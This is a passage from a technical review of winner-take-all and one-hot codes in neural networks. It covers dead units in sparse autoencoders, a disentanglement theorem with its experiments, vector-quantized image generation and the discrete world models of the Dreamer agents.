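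The exponents started at 0 and could have risen to 1 in training, but they stayed low. A single exponent shared by all units settled at about 0.26. When each unit had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

Naihin and Stambler tested how the score affects dead units by training autoencoders without the auxiliary loss on three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B. Giving each unit its own exponent lowered the share of dead units from 61% to 41% in layer 9, from 83% to 72% in layer 18 and from 78% to 28% in layer 27. A shared exponent did slightly worse than the ordinary score in layer 18. On the smaller model Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary score left 54–69% of units dead, while the cosine score left at most 0.1%. These autoencoders all started with b at the geometric median, so centring alone had not kept their units alive.

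With the auxiliary loss, at least 99% of units were alive with either score, but they responded to different things. Of the 64,450 live units in the ordinary-score autoencoder, 55,789 had no close counterpart in the cosine-score autoencoder, and 86% of these unmatched units' activity was on the quarter of tokens with the greatest length. The cosine score produced more units that matched concepts people recognize, although the two autoencoders reconstructed the activations equally well. The auxiliary loss can keep units active without making them respond to what an input contains.

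When units compete separately for each input, the input's length multiplies all their scores equally, so it can't change their order if the units' weight rows are equally long and nothing else is added to the scores. Naihin and Stambler still found an advantage for cosine scoring with this kind of competition, and point out that rows of unequal length also distort the ordinary score. The advantage disappeared in the deep layers of some older models, which subtract the average from each activation vector before rescaling it. Naihin and Stambler suggest that the vector's length may carry useful information in those layers.

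### Units that count as dead but still win

Whether a unit counts as dead depends on how many inputs the researcher checks. Simon and colleagues used a window of 256,000 inputs during training, and Gao and colleagues used 10 million. A unit that wins at random on one input in a million has a 77% chance of never winning in the shorter window and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of never winning in the longer one.

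Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found such units in autoencoders trained on artificial data. Each input combined about 34 directions from a known set of 16,384, and the autoencoders had 4,096 units. When an average of only 15 units won per input, the number of dead units rose despite the auxiliary loss. Many of these units still won occasionally, but far less often than the window required. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that training had settled into a poor local optimum.

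A unit that wins once in a million inputs does get gradients, but very few. The training runs used 200 million inputs in batches of 1,024, so such a unit would have won about 200 times in 195,000 steps.

The problem was worst in Matryoshka autoencoders, in which the first 128 units, the first 512 and the first 2,048 must each reconstruct the input without the rest. The standard auxiliary loss trains every dead unit on the error that remains when all 4,096 units are used. A dead unit among the first 128 should instead learn from the much larger error that remains when only those 128 are used. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each set its own auxiliary loss, which reduced the number of dead units but didn't eliminate them.

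### Jumps when the ranking changes

A top-k layer's output changes smoothly while the same units win, and jumps when a different unit replaces one of the winners. With k = 2, scores of (1, 2, −1, 0.5) give (1, 2, 0, 0). Raising the last score to 0.99 changes nothing, but at 1.01 the output becomes (0, 2, 0, 1.01). If the next layer's weight matrix has rows (5, 0), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (0, 4), that layer's output jumps from (7, 6) to (2, 10.04). A rectified linear unit doesn't cause such jumps, because its output rises from zero when it switches on.

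Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, tried to use these jumps as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make a classifier give the wrong answer. An attacker with full access to the network usually finds such changes by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. To make that gradient useless, the researchers replaced the usual activation functions with top-k layers. They argued that the jumps would block the attacker's search without harming training, and reported that their networks withstood such attacks better than ordinary ones in every case they tested.

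Other researchers soon questioned whether the networks had become any harder to fool. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that even a small change to the input alters which units are active and can cause a large jump in the network's predictions. The derivative at a point describes the network's behavior only up to the next jump, so an attacker can learn almost nothing from it about the effect of slightly larger changes. Adversarial examples could still exist even though the derivative did not show which direction to search in.

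*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that attackers with full access to the networks could fool them after all, using attacks designed for this defence. Researchers ran a standard gradient attack for longer, 400 steps in all, and improved the gradient estimate by averaging over nearby inputs, which smooths out the jumps and shows the overall slope of the loss.

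## When one-hot groups recover the hidden categories of the data

A winner-take-all layer can use all its units and still produce codes that are hard to interpret. Suppose a network receives pictures of red and blue squares and circles, and its bottleneck has two groups of two units. The first group could represent colour and the second shape. But the second group could instead separate red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. Either way, the code distinguishes all four kinds of picture, so it carries the same information.

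Gutheil and colleagues proved that if a network with a grouped one-hot bottleneck solves enough suitable tasks perfectly, each group must represent one hidden variable and each unit one of its categories. This rules out the second code under those conditions. Researchers call a code disentangled when it separates the hidden variables in this way.

### The data, the network and the tasks

The data come from m hidden variables, such as colour and shape. Each variable has a one-hot vector with one entry per category, and placing these vectors side by side gives a vector z with l entries. A red square is z = (1, 0, 1, 0), where the entries stand for red, blue, square and circle.

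The network receives x = Φ(z), a scrambled version of the hidden vector z. It is not given Φ, which can be highly nonlinear but never maps two different vectors z to the same x. In most of the experiments, Φ was a neural network with random, frozen weights. The encoder turns x into a grouped one-hot code ẑ, with one group per hidden variable and one unit per category. A linear readout with sigmoid outputs uses this code to solve n tasks.

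Each task has two classes of input, which differ in how often each category occurs. The network has to predict the probability that an input came from class 1. If category j has probability p_j in class 1 and q_j in class 0, and the variables are independent within each class, Bayes' rule gives

P(class 1 | z) = σ(Σ_j w_j z_j + b), with w_j = ln(p_j/q_j),

where σ is the sigmoid and b is the logarithm of the prior odds. The sum inside the sigmoid is the log-odds of class 1. As in the readout, the weights can absorb the constant (by adding b/m to each), and the formula becomes σ(Wz) for all the tasks together.

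### The proof for two variables

The theorem can't fix the order of the groups or of the units within them, because these are arbitrary. It states that ẑ equals z apart from such reordering. For colour and shape, the proof takes six steps:

1. The sigmoid gives different outputs for different inputs. If the predictions are perfect, the readout's sums must therefore equal the true log-odds, so Vẑ = Wz, where V holds the readout weights.
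2. If W has full rank, solving this equation for z makes each entry of z a weighted sum of the entries of ẑ.
3. Different kinds of picture must therefore have different codes. There are four kinds and four possible codes, so every code occurs.
4. Write the code as (u, 1 − u, v, 1 − v), where u and v are each 0 or 1. Let r be 1 for red and 0 for blue. By step 2, r = c + αu + βv for some numbers c, α and β.
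5. Changing u from 0 to 1 changes r by α, so α is −1, 0 or 1, and the same holds for β. If neither were zero, r would take three values, such as c, c + 1 and c + 2. If both were zero, r would never change. So r depends on exactly one group, in which one unit wins for red and the other for blue.
6. Shape also depends on exactly one group. It can't be the colour group, because colour would then determine shape, and all four combinations occur.

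With more categories, the same steps show that a category is present exactly when the winner of one group belongs to a particular set of units. If every variable has five categories, each category occurs in a fifth of all combinations and each unit wins in a fifth of all codes, so the set contains just one unit. Two categories of the same variable must share a group, because otherwise some code would indicate both.

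There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the four codes to the four kinds of picture, but in only eight does one group represent colour and the other shape. A task with weights of 2 for red, 1 for square and 0 for the rest shows why the other 16 fail. The log-odds are 3 for a red square, 2 for a red circle, 1 for a blue square and 0 for a blue circle. Suppose one group represents colour and the other represents whether the picture is a red square or blue circle. Switching the second group to "yes" must raise the sum from 2 to 3 for red pictures but lower it from 1 to 0 for blue ones. The readout can't do both, because it adds a fixed number for each winner. A nonlinear readout could do both, so the theorem would fail if the readout were nonlinear.

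### What the competition adds

In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) proved a similar theorem for continuous hidden variables and networks without a WTA layer. If there are at least as many independent tasks as hidden dimensions and the observations are noisy, an optimal classifier must encode an estimate of the hidden variables. When its outputs are sigmoids, a linear readout can recover that estimate. But single units in their trained networks responded to mixtures of variables.

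Linear recovery doesn't rule this out. *DSReg* (2026) points out that rotating a set of recovered variables gives a new set that is just as easy to recover linearly, though each new coordinate may mix several of the old ones. If one coordinate mixes an object's position with the lighting, a controller that can change only that coordinate can't move the object without changing the lighting. Rotating a one-hot code usually produces entries other than 0 and 1, which a WTA layer can't output.

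Other constraints can determine what single units represent. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) derives conditions under which requiring non-negative activity makes all optimal networks contain the same units, though their order may differ.

### Where the theorem stops applying

The proof requires exactly correct probabilities. If the network only had to give the more likely class, the readout's sums wouldn't have to equal the log-odds, and step 1 would fail. Vafidis and colleagues need noisy observations for a similar reason. Without noise, their outputs saturate at 0 or 1 and no longer indicate how far an input lies from the boundary between classes. Gutheil and colleagues leave open whether more natural tasks, such as reconstructing or predicting inputs, would produce the same codes. Their theorem also doesn't cover nearly perfect predictions.

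Each group must have as many units as its hidden variable has categories. With spare units, there are more possible codes than inputs, so step 3 no longer shows that every code occurs. The proof covers variables with equal numbers of categories, and Gutheil and colleagues expect it to extend to unequal numbers.

Every combination of categories must also occur in the data. If every red picture were a square and every blue one a circle, no task could separate colour from shape. Real data often lack many combinations, so this may be the hardest assumption to meet in practice.

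### How many tasks are enough

Full rank requires at least l tasks, one for each category, so five variables with five categories each need 25 tasks. Fewer tasks are enough for the theorem, although Gutheil and colleagues don't derive the smaller number.

The entries for each variable sum to 1, so its last entry equals 1 minus the others. Leaving out the last entry for every variable gives a shorter vector z̃ with l − m entries, and

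Wz = W̃z̃ + constant,

where each column of W̃ holds one category's weights minus those of the last category of the same variable. If the columns of W̃ are linearly independent, the log-odds determine z̃ and therefore z. The weights on ẑ can again absorb the constant, so steps 3 to 6 work as before.

So l − m independent tasks are enough, which is 20 for five variables with five categories each and two for the example with colour and shape. Because z can also vary in l − m dimensions, this matches the condition Vafidis and colleagues found for continuous variables.

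Gutheil and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of tasks, with five runs for each. The average error is the mean difference between the predicted and true probabilities:

| Tasks | Runs with perfect predictions | Lowest average error in any run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0 of 5 | 0.093 |
| 15 | 0 of 5 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 3 of 5 | 0.000000008 |
| 25 | 2 of 5 | 0.000000009 |
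| 30 | 3 of 5 | 0.00000003 |

All eight runs with perfect predictions recovered the hidden categories. They succeeded at 20 tasks, as the lower count predicts, while the full-rank condition would have required 25.

The failures with fewer than 20 tasks are weaker evidence, because training didn't find a perfect solution in those runs. Such a solution exists for any number of tasks, since the encoder could always output the hidden categories. These runs therefore don't show whether a network that solved 15 tasks perfectly would have had a different code.

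Fewer than l − m tasks can be enough. In the example with log-odds of 3, 2, 1 and 0, only the eight correct codes can produce these four values by adding one number per group, so a single task determines the code. If red and square each had a weight of 1, however, red circles and blue squares would have the same log-odds and could share a code. With l − m independent tasks, the result holds whatever the weights are.

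### Training at a high temperature

Gutheil and colleagues first tried using softmax groups to train a network that meets the theorem's conditions. No clear winner emerged in the outputs, and the networks didn't recover the hidden variables.

A small example shows why the task loss doesn't remove the blur. Let r be 1 for red and h be 1 for square, and suppose the first units of two softmax groups output

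0.2 + 0.4r + 0.2h and 0.2 + 0.2r + 0.4h.

Both groups mix colour with shape, but a linear readout can solve these two equations for r and h and predict every task perfectly. The loss is then at its minimum, so training does not push the outputs to become one-hot.

In *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*, Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023) saw a related problem in autoencoders with softmax codes. Some networks learned codes that were not fully discrete, and these networks separated the hidden variables less well. On most datasets, the researchers could predict without labels how well a network separated the variables by measuring how much the training objective changed when they rounded the code to one-hot vectors.

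Gutheil and colleagues therefore used hard winners and the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator. The temperature started at 6 for groups that matched the hidden variables and at 20 for larger groups, and decayed by a factor of 0.999. If the decay applies once per epoch, a temperature that starts at 20 is still about 7 after 1,000 epochs, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that this estimator worked best at 1 or below. The learning rate was also high, starting between 0.005 and 0.02 and falling along a cosine curve to 0.000001.

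The temperature affects only the backward pass, so raising it spreads the gradient over more units without making the choice of winner more random. If a unit's noisy score is 5 points below the winner's, its softmax weight is 0.7% of the winner's at a temperature of 1, but 78% at a temperature of 20. Even units far from winning can therefore learn. Gutheil and colleagues explain that the high temperature and learning rate let the network explore different ways of assigning categories to units, while the decay lets it settle on one.

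Such a high temperature heavily biases the gradient estimate, but the bias disappears at a perfect solution. The estimator uses slopes equal to the prediction errors multiplied by the readout weights, so when all the errors are zero, the estimate is also zero at any temperature. This may be why a crude estimator could reach errors below one in ten million here. The same reasoning would not apply to tasks that no network can solve perfectly.

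### Results with five runs each

The test with matching groups used five variables with five categories each. In a second test, the variables had 5, 8, 5, 3 and 9 categories, but every group had ten units, because a designer rarely knows the number of categories. A third test added five variables that affected the input but none of the tasks.

The last test used a coloured version of dSprites, a standard set of images of simple shapes. The 1,920 images covered every combination of three shapes, ten colours, eight horizontal positions and eight vertical positions.

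| Data | Groups | Runs that recovered every category | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching groups, 25 categories | 5 of 5 units | 3 of 5 | Did not solve the tasks perfectly |
| Oversized groups, 30 categories | 5 of 10 units | 4 of 5 | 28 of 30 categories |
| Oversized groups, irrelevant variables added | 5 of 10 units | 5 of 5 | None |
| Coloured dSprites, 29 categories | 4 of 10 units | 3 of 5 | 28 and 26 of 29 categories |

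With larger groups, several units often represented the same category. Gutheil and colleagues count this as a symbolic representation if each category has a set of units, at least one of which is active when the category is present and none of which is active when it is absent.

This definition allows the sets to overlap, so a single group with one unit for each combination of colour and shape would also qualify, since "red" would be the set of units for red squares and red circles. Gutheil and colleagues therefore also counted how many variables had all their categories in a single group. In the three successful dSprites runs, all four variables did.

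The dSprites runs also show that low task error is not a reliable sign of success. The run that recovered only 26 categories had an average error of 0.00020, almost the same as the 0.00018 and 0.00019 of the successful runs.

The paper's main text and appendix disagree on some training details. The main text gives 10,000 training inputs for 10,000 epochs and 30 tasks for the matching groups, while the appendix gives 100,000 inputs for 1,000 epochs and 25 tasks. Both versions amount to 100 million presentations, but they differ in how many combinations the encoder sees. In the test with oversized groups, a random sample of 10,000 inputs would miss about 16% of the 5,400 possible combinations, while a sample of 100,000 would almost certainly include them all. It is therefore unclear whether the encoder was ever tested on a combination absent from its training data.

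### Leakage through spare units

The failed run with oversized groups shows how spare units can weaken the result. Two units in one group both responded to the same two categories of an eight-category variable, so that group alone didn't distinguish them. Another group, which had ten units for a three-category variable, used different units for the same category depending on which of the first variable's two ambiguous categories was present.

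A linear readout can use such a code. Suppose one color unit wins for both red and orange, but the shape group has two units for squares, one for red squares and one for orange squares. The readout adds one row of weights from each group, so its predictions are correct if the rows of the two square units differ by exactly the difference between the weights for orange and red. This also works for other shapes that have spare units. A group with exactly one unit per shape cannot also distinguish red from orange.

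For dSprites, Gutheil and colleagues added a penalty of 0.0003 times the sum of the absolute readout weights. Each unit that contributes to the predictions needs its own row of weights, so using several units for one category incurs a larger penalty than using one. Preliminary runs without the penalty produced weaker symbolic codes. Even with it, two of the five final runs failed, so the penalty reduces leakage but does not prevent it.

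In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) give a theoretical reason why sparse readouts can help. They proved that without a penalty, a linear readout can make the same predictions from any invertible linear mixture of the true variables as from the variables themselves. But if each task depends on only a few variables and the readout has to be equally sparse, then under further conditions on the tasks, the best features are the true variables, apart from their order and scale. The theorem doesn't cover the dSprites experiment, where every task depends on all the variables, so the evidence for the penalty there is the comparison with the preliminary runs.

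### Learning a new task from few examples

To test whether the codes were useful, Gutheil and colleagues trained new classifiers on a task that the encoder had not seen. One classifier received the one-hot code and another the scrambled input x. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of class 1 above a random example of class 0. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

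| Test | Training examples | One-hot code | Scrambled input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations held out | 100 | 0.993 | 0.796 |
| Random combinations held out | 4,400 | 1.000 | 0.973 |
| One pair of categories held out | 100 | 0.987 | 0.737 |
| One pair of categories held out | 4,400 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| One variable constant in training | 1,080 | 0.999 | 0.864 |
| Pair held out, irrelevant variables added | 100 | 0.895 | 0.764 |
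| Pair held out, irrelevant variables added | 4,400 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| dSprites, rectangles in three colours held out | 100 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| dSprites, rectangles in three colours held out | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.938 |

The one-hot code scored higher in every test, and the difference was largest with few examples. This is plausible because a linear function of 30 categories in five groups has only 30 − 5 + 1 = 26 free parameters, and 100 examples can be enough to determine them.

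But the comparison favours the one-hot code. The encoder had already trained on 50 tasks with inputs drawn from all combinations, including those the new classifier would not see until the test. The classifier on the scrambled input had no such prior training. The new task was also linear in the hidden categories, like the old ones, so its weights are a combination of the old tasks' weights. Any network that had solved the old tasks could therefore compute the new log-odds by combining its existing outputs, with or without a WTA layer.

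A fairer comparison would use an ordinary network trained on the same tasks. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found that such networks also learn new tasks from few examples and generalize reliably. Gutheil and colleagues' experiments therefore show that the recovered categories are useful, but not that the one-hot form makes them useful.

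The gap also comes partly from difficulty learning the task, not only from poor generalization. With one pair held out and 4,400 examples, the classifier on the scrambled input scored 0.917 on both its training data and the test data.

### Why the tasks are necessary

Recovering hidden variables from inputs alone is impossible without further assumptions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this for independent continuous variables in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Any such set has infinitely many ways to mix all its variables without changing their overall distribution. A model built on the mixed variables can then produce the same data as one built on the originals, so the data alone cannot determine which is correct.

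"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports results from more than 12,000 models, trained with six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and training settings had more effect than the choice of method on how well a model separated the hidden factors in the data. Better separation didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks.

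The same difficulty arises with categories, although their theorem doesn't cover them because it is about variables with a probability density. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, point out that a model can relabel its hidden states in any one-to-one way and reverse the relabelling when it generates the data. If the four kinds of coloured shape are equally common, all 24 ways of assigning codes to them explain the pictures equally well.

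The tasks of Gutheil and colleagues provide the missing information because the log-odds of their correct answers are linear in the hidden categories. The tasks therefore also determine which categories the network recovers, and these may not be the ones a person would choose. If the log-odds were linear in colour and in whether a picture is a red square or blue circle, the same theorem would guarantee a code for those two variables instead of colour and shape.

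Other assumptions can replace the tasks. Zhang and colleagues assume that each observed quantity depends on only some of the hidden variables. Under mild conditions, the data alone then determine the hidden variables up to relabelling, except for a negligible set of parameter values.

Friede and colleagues rely on the shape of the code, giving each categorical variable evenly spaced values on a line so that the codes lie on a grid. Each point's nearest neighbours lie along the grid's axes, and most rotations move the points off the grid, whereas a cloud of Gaussian codes can have the same distribution after any rotation. On images that varied only in horizontal and vertical position, Gaussian codes were often rotated, while grid codes generally followed the two positions more closely, though the grid does not guarantee this.

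### The case for mixed codes

Even if a network can give every category its own unit, that code may not be the best. Many neurons in the brain have mixed selectivity, which *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes as the capacity to encode a combination of variables. The main argument for mixing is flexibility. If separate groups encode colour and shape, a linear readout can't distinguish red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares. A unit for each of these four combinations lets the readout make this distinction and divide the combinations in any other way.

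This flexibility takes many more units and examples. For five variables with five categories each, a code with a unit for every combination needs 3,125 units instead of 25. A linear readout has to learn a separate weight for each unit, so it can't generalize to combinations missing from the training data.

Only nonlinear mixing offers this advantage. A linear readout can compute nothing from a rotated code that it couldn't compute from the original, as Lachapelle and colleagues' result on linear mixtures implies. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes also represent information more reliably and efficiently, even when no task depends on the combinations.

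Generalizing to new combinations requires some separation of variables, but not separate units. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) studied linear classifiers that are trained on some combinations and must work on all of them. They proved that, for variables with two values and under certain training conditions, the representation must be a sum of one part per variable, with changes in different variables at right angles to each other. A grouped one-hot code has this form, and so does any rotation of it.

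Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found separable functions in networks whose units are mixed. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks, then tried to disable one of two unrelated tasks without harming the other. In networks with tanh units, switching off selected units gave a separation score of 0.00. Removing directions found by rotating the activations gave 0.37, and using a more general linear transformation to find them gave 0.47. Changing one function of a network may therefore not require one unit per category, although finding the right directions takes an extra training step that a symbolic code would avoid.

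Separate variables don't guarantee generalization either. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) describes networks that received an object's two coordinates as separate inputs and had to draw a spot at that position. The study found that standard networks trained on part of the plane failed elsewhere because their later layers mixed the coordinates again. The linear readout that Gutheil and colleagues used has no later layers where this could happen, but a deep decoder after a one-hot bottleneck would.

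The brain may use both kinds of code at different stages of learning. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 neurons in two macaques that were learning which combinations of colour and shape led to a reward. The rule was an exclusive-or, so neither feature alone predicted the reward. Early in learning, the neurons' responses were randomly mixed, and a linear decoder could read colour, shape and the rule from them. Later, information about colour and shape declined while information about the rule remained. When the animals met new stimuli that followed the same rule, the neurons came to represent the rule in a form that applied to both the old and the new stimuli.

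## Using one-hot codes for generation and for learning agents

A discrete code can be useful even if nobody knows what its symbols mean. A second network can learn which symbols tend to follow which, and a search program can recognize a state it has visited before by comparing two codes.

### Generating images from code indices

Image generators based on vector quantization train in two stages. In the first, an encoder, a codebook and a decoder learn to reconstruct images, usually with the losses of a VQ-VAE. The designer then freezes them and turns every training image into a grid of code indices. Read row by row, the grid is a sequence r_1, …, r_T. In the second stage, a sequence model of the kind used for language learns the probability

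p(r_1, …, r_T) = Π_t p(r_t | r_1, …, r_(t−1)).

At each position, the model outputs a softmax over all K codes, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the correct code. To make a new image, the model samples one index at a time, and the decoder turns the corresponding code vectors into pixels.

In the tests by Fang and colleagues, the code's full capacity was 8,192 bits per photograph. A sequence model that had learned nothing would need all of those bits, and every regularity it learns among the codes reduces the number it needs.

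Spreading those bits over 1,024 indices with 256 possible values each, instead of 512 with 65,536, would make the softmax much smaller. But the model would have to draw twice as many indices, and a transformer's attention would compare four times as many pairs of positions.

Dividing the model into stages has two drawbacks. The generator can't restore details that the quantizer has discarded, and the first stage's loss doesn't favour codes that are easy to predict. However, a designer can change one stage without redesigning the other. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) applies this to agents that receive several kinds of observation, using separate tokenizers to convert them into one shared set of tokens.

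### Predicting two outcomes instead of their average

Suppose a ball rolls to position −1 or +1 with equal probability, and a network has to predict where it will be. If the network outputs a single number ŷ and trains with a squared error, its expected loss is

½(ŷ + 1)² + ½(ŷ − 1)² = ŷ² + 1.

The best prediction is 0, a position the ball never reaches. A classifier with one unit for each outcome instead learns the probabilities (½, ½), so every sample is a position the ball can reach.

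Predicting a variance as well doesn't solve the problem, because the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its density is still 1.65 times higher at 0 than at either real outcome. The error gets worse when a model feeds its predictions back in to predict several steps ahead, because the second step starts from a state that never occurred in training.

Codes with several groups can bring back a version of the same problem. Suppose a lamp turns red whenever the ball goes left and green whenever it goes right. One group encodes the ball's direction and another encodes the lamp's color. A predictor that treats the groups as independent gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%, so half its samples are impossible. A sequence model avoids this by drawing the first index and then conditioning the second on it.

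Continuous codes can also represent both outcomes, with a suitable generator. Flow matching starts from a random Gaussian number x and moves it towards the data in small steps. At time τ, which runs from 0 to 1, the network predicts the direction from noise to data. It trains with a squared error, so it still learns an average, but the average depends on x. In the ball example, the best prediction is

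v = (tanh(τx/(1 − τ)²) − x)/(1 − τ).

With four steps, a starting point of x = 0.5 moves to 0.375, 0.305, 0.425 and finally 1.00. A starting point of −0.5 follows the mirror image of this path to −1.00, so half of all starting points end at each outcome. The averaging comes from making a single squared-error prediction, and a one-hot code is just one way to avoid it.

### Discrete and continuous image codes

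The original VQ-VAE modelled small photographs almost as well as an autoencoder with continuous codes, and its discrete codes were much more compact. In later tests by Fang and colleagues, a vector of 16 numbers would take 256 bits at 16 bits per number, while its code index takes 16 bits.

Published scores for newer image tokenizers are weak evidence about whether the code should be discrete. Fang and colleagues list systems that differ in architecture, training images and the second network used to evaluate their reconstructions. Training took about 400 A100 GPU-hours for LlamaGen's tokenizer and 12,800 for UniTok. These two discrete tokenizers differ so much in computation that a gap in scores between a discrete and a continuous one could easily have nothing to do with quantization. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing quantizers on the same encoder outputs with the same number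 of bits. Continuous codes are even harder to compare fairly because they have no fixed number of bits.

People often blame continuous codes for blurry images. *World Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the blur to decoders that predict each pixel with a Gaussian, which amounts to minimizing squared error. If that is the cause, a discrete code with the same decoder would also blur any detail missing from the code.

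### One-hot codes in the Dreamer agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, so they can practise without acting in the real environment. The best-known world models with one-hot codes belong to the Dreamer series. The first Dreamer represented each moment with Gaussian random numbers. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which replaced these numbers with 32 groups of 32 competing units.

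The resulting code has 1,024 entries, 32 of them equal to 1, and carries at most 32 × 5 = 160 bits. At each moment, the world model works as follows:

1. A recurrent network updates its memory h from the previous memory, code and action.
2. The encoder combines h with the current image and draws one winner in each group.
3. A predictor estimates the winners' probabilities from h alone, without the image.
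4. Other networks use h and the code to reconstruct the image and predict the reward.

The straight-through estimator passes the gradient through the draw in step 2. The loss also includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σ_i q_i ln(q_i/p_i) for each group, where q holds the encoder's probabilities and p the predictor's. This term trains the predictor to predict the code and the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. Hafner and colleagues gave the predictor 80% of the weight to avoid pulling the encoder's probabilities toward those of a poorly trained predictor.

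Once the predictor works, the agent can practise on codes alone, without generating any images. It starts from a real moment and chooses actions, and the predictor supplies the next 15 codes. During training on an Atari game, DreamerV2 learned from 468 billion imagined states but only 50 million real inputs.

DreamerV2 reached human-level performance on a benchmark of 55 Atari games. When Hafner and colleagues switched it back to Gaussian codes, performance fell on 42 games, rose on eight and stayed within 5% on five. The median score fell from 1.64 to 1.08, on a scale where 1 is a professional gamer's score.

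"Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models" does not establish why its one-hot codes helped, but it suggests several possible reasons. A categorical predictor can represent several possible futures, and a sparse code might generalize better. Straight-through gradients might be less likely to explode or vanish, and discrete codes might suit sudden events such as an enemy disappearing. The comparison changed all of these factors at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

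Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, kept the one-hot codes for DreamerV3 but changed how the probabilities are computed. In earlier experiments, they had seen occasional spikes in the KL loss. These can occur when the predictor is almost certain that a unit won't win and the encoder then picks it. A unit with a predicted probability of 10⁻¹² adds 27.6 to the loss if it wins. DreamerV3 therefore mixes a small uniform share into both sets of probabilities:

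p_i = 0.99·softmax(a)_i + 0.01/32.

No probability can fall below 1 in 3,200, so the loss for one group can't exceed ln 3,200, or about 8.1. The encoder also draws each unit at least once in 3,200 samples on average. But the floor weakens the gradient that would raise an unlikely unit's predicted probability. If the softmax gives a unit one chance in a million, that gradient is about 0.3% of what it would be without the floor.

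DreamerV3's predictor treats the 32 groups as independent once h is known, so it could produce impossible combinations like those in the ball and lamp example. Hafner and colleagues rely on the encoder to learn codes for which this simple predictor is adequate. With the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods on more than 150 tasks, and it was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a curriculum. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the one-hot codes contributed.

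By 2025, categorical codes were the default in several of the most competitive world models for single agents, according to *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The Dreamer series has since switched to continuous codes. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, uses flow matching on these codes and runs in real time on one graphics processor.

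Other direct comparisons also favour discrete codes, though not always by much. In a driving simulation, *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) reports that replacing discrete codes with Gaussian ones lowered the final performance. *DreamingV2* (2022) varied both the type of code and whether the world model had to reconstruct images. These are the scores on a robot-arm task called Door:

| World model | Continuous code | Discrete code |
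|---|---|---|
| Reconstructs images | 154 ± 32 | 190 ± 126 |
| Does not reconstruct images | 319 ± 173 | 383 ± 143 |

The discrete code had a higher average in both rows, but the differences were much smaller than the spread. Dropping reconstruction roughly doubled the score with either code.

### Is it the discreteness or the form of the code?

A VQ-VAE can pass on its choice of code as either the winner's one-hot index or the winner's code vector. Both are discrete and contain the same information. Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, used this equivalence to test whether discreteness alone explains the benefit of discrete representations.

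Meyer and colleagues worked with small grid worlds in which an agent has to pass through a gap in a wall, or pick up a key and open a door. They first trained autoencoders on a million random moves, then froze them and trained world models on their codes. World models with continuous codes often failed to predict rare events, such as picking up the key. Those with one-hot codes predicted them more accurately. All the models could represent several outcomes because they included a component that learns a distribution over them, so simple averaging of outcomes can't explain the difference in accuracy.

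For the main test, both world models used the same VQ-VAE, with 64 code vectors of 64 dimensions each, so the two kinds of input had the same size. The model that used one-hot codes was far more accurate. It was trained with cross-entropy and the model that used code vectors with squared error, but Meyer and colleagues had also tried squared error with one-hot codes and found that it made little difference.

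The result is surprising because a linear layer can map any 64 linearly independent vectors to any 64 output vectors, just as it can with one-hot inputs. The one-hot form must therefore make an already possible task easier to learn. Consistent with this, the gap between one-hot and continuous codes disappeared when Meyer and colleagues made the world models large enough. They also note that they did not separate the effect of the one-hot form from the effects of sparsity and binary values.

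In *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result with simulated robots. Their latent state has 512 entries, each with one of 15 codes. Each code has two coordinates, and the layer rounds one to five levels and the other to three, as in finite scalar quantization.

The experiments changed one part of the world model at a time. With a squared-error loss in both cases, switching from continuous to rounded states let the agent learn from less experience. Sampling the next code and training with cross-entropy reduced the experience needed further. Cross-entropy without sampling did not, so the extra gain seems to come from the sampling. Sampling continuous states instead, from either a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians, did far worse on a set of manipulation tasks.

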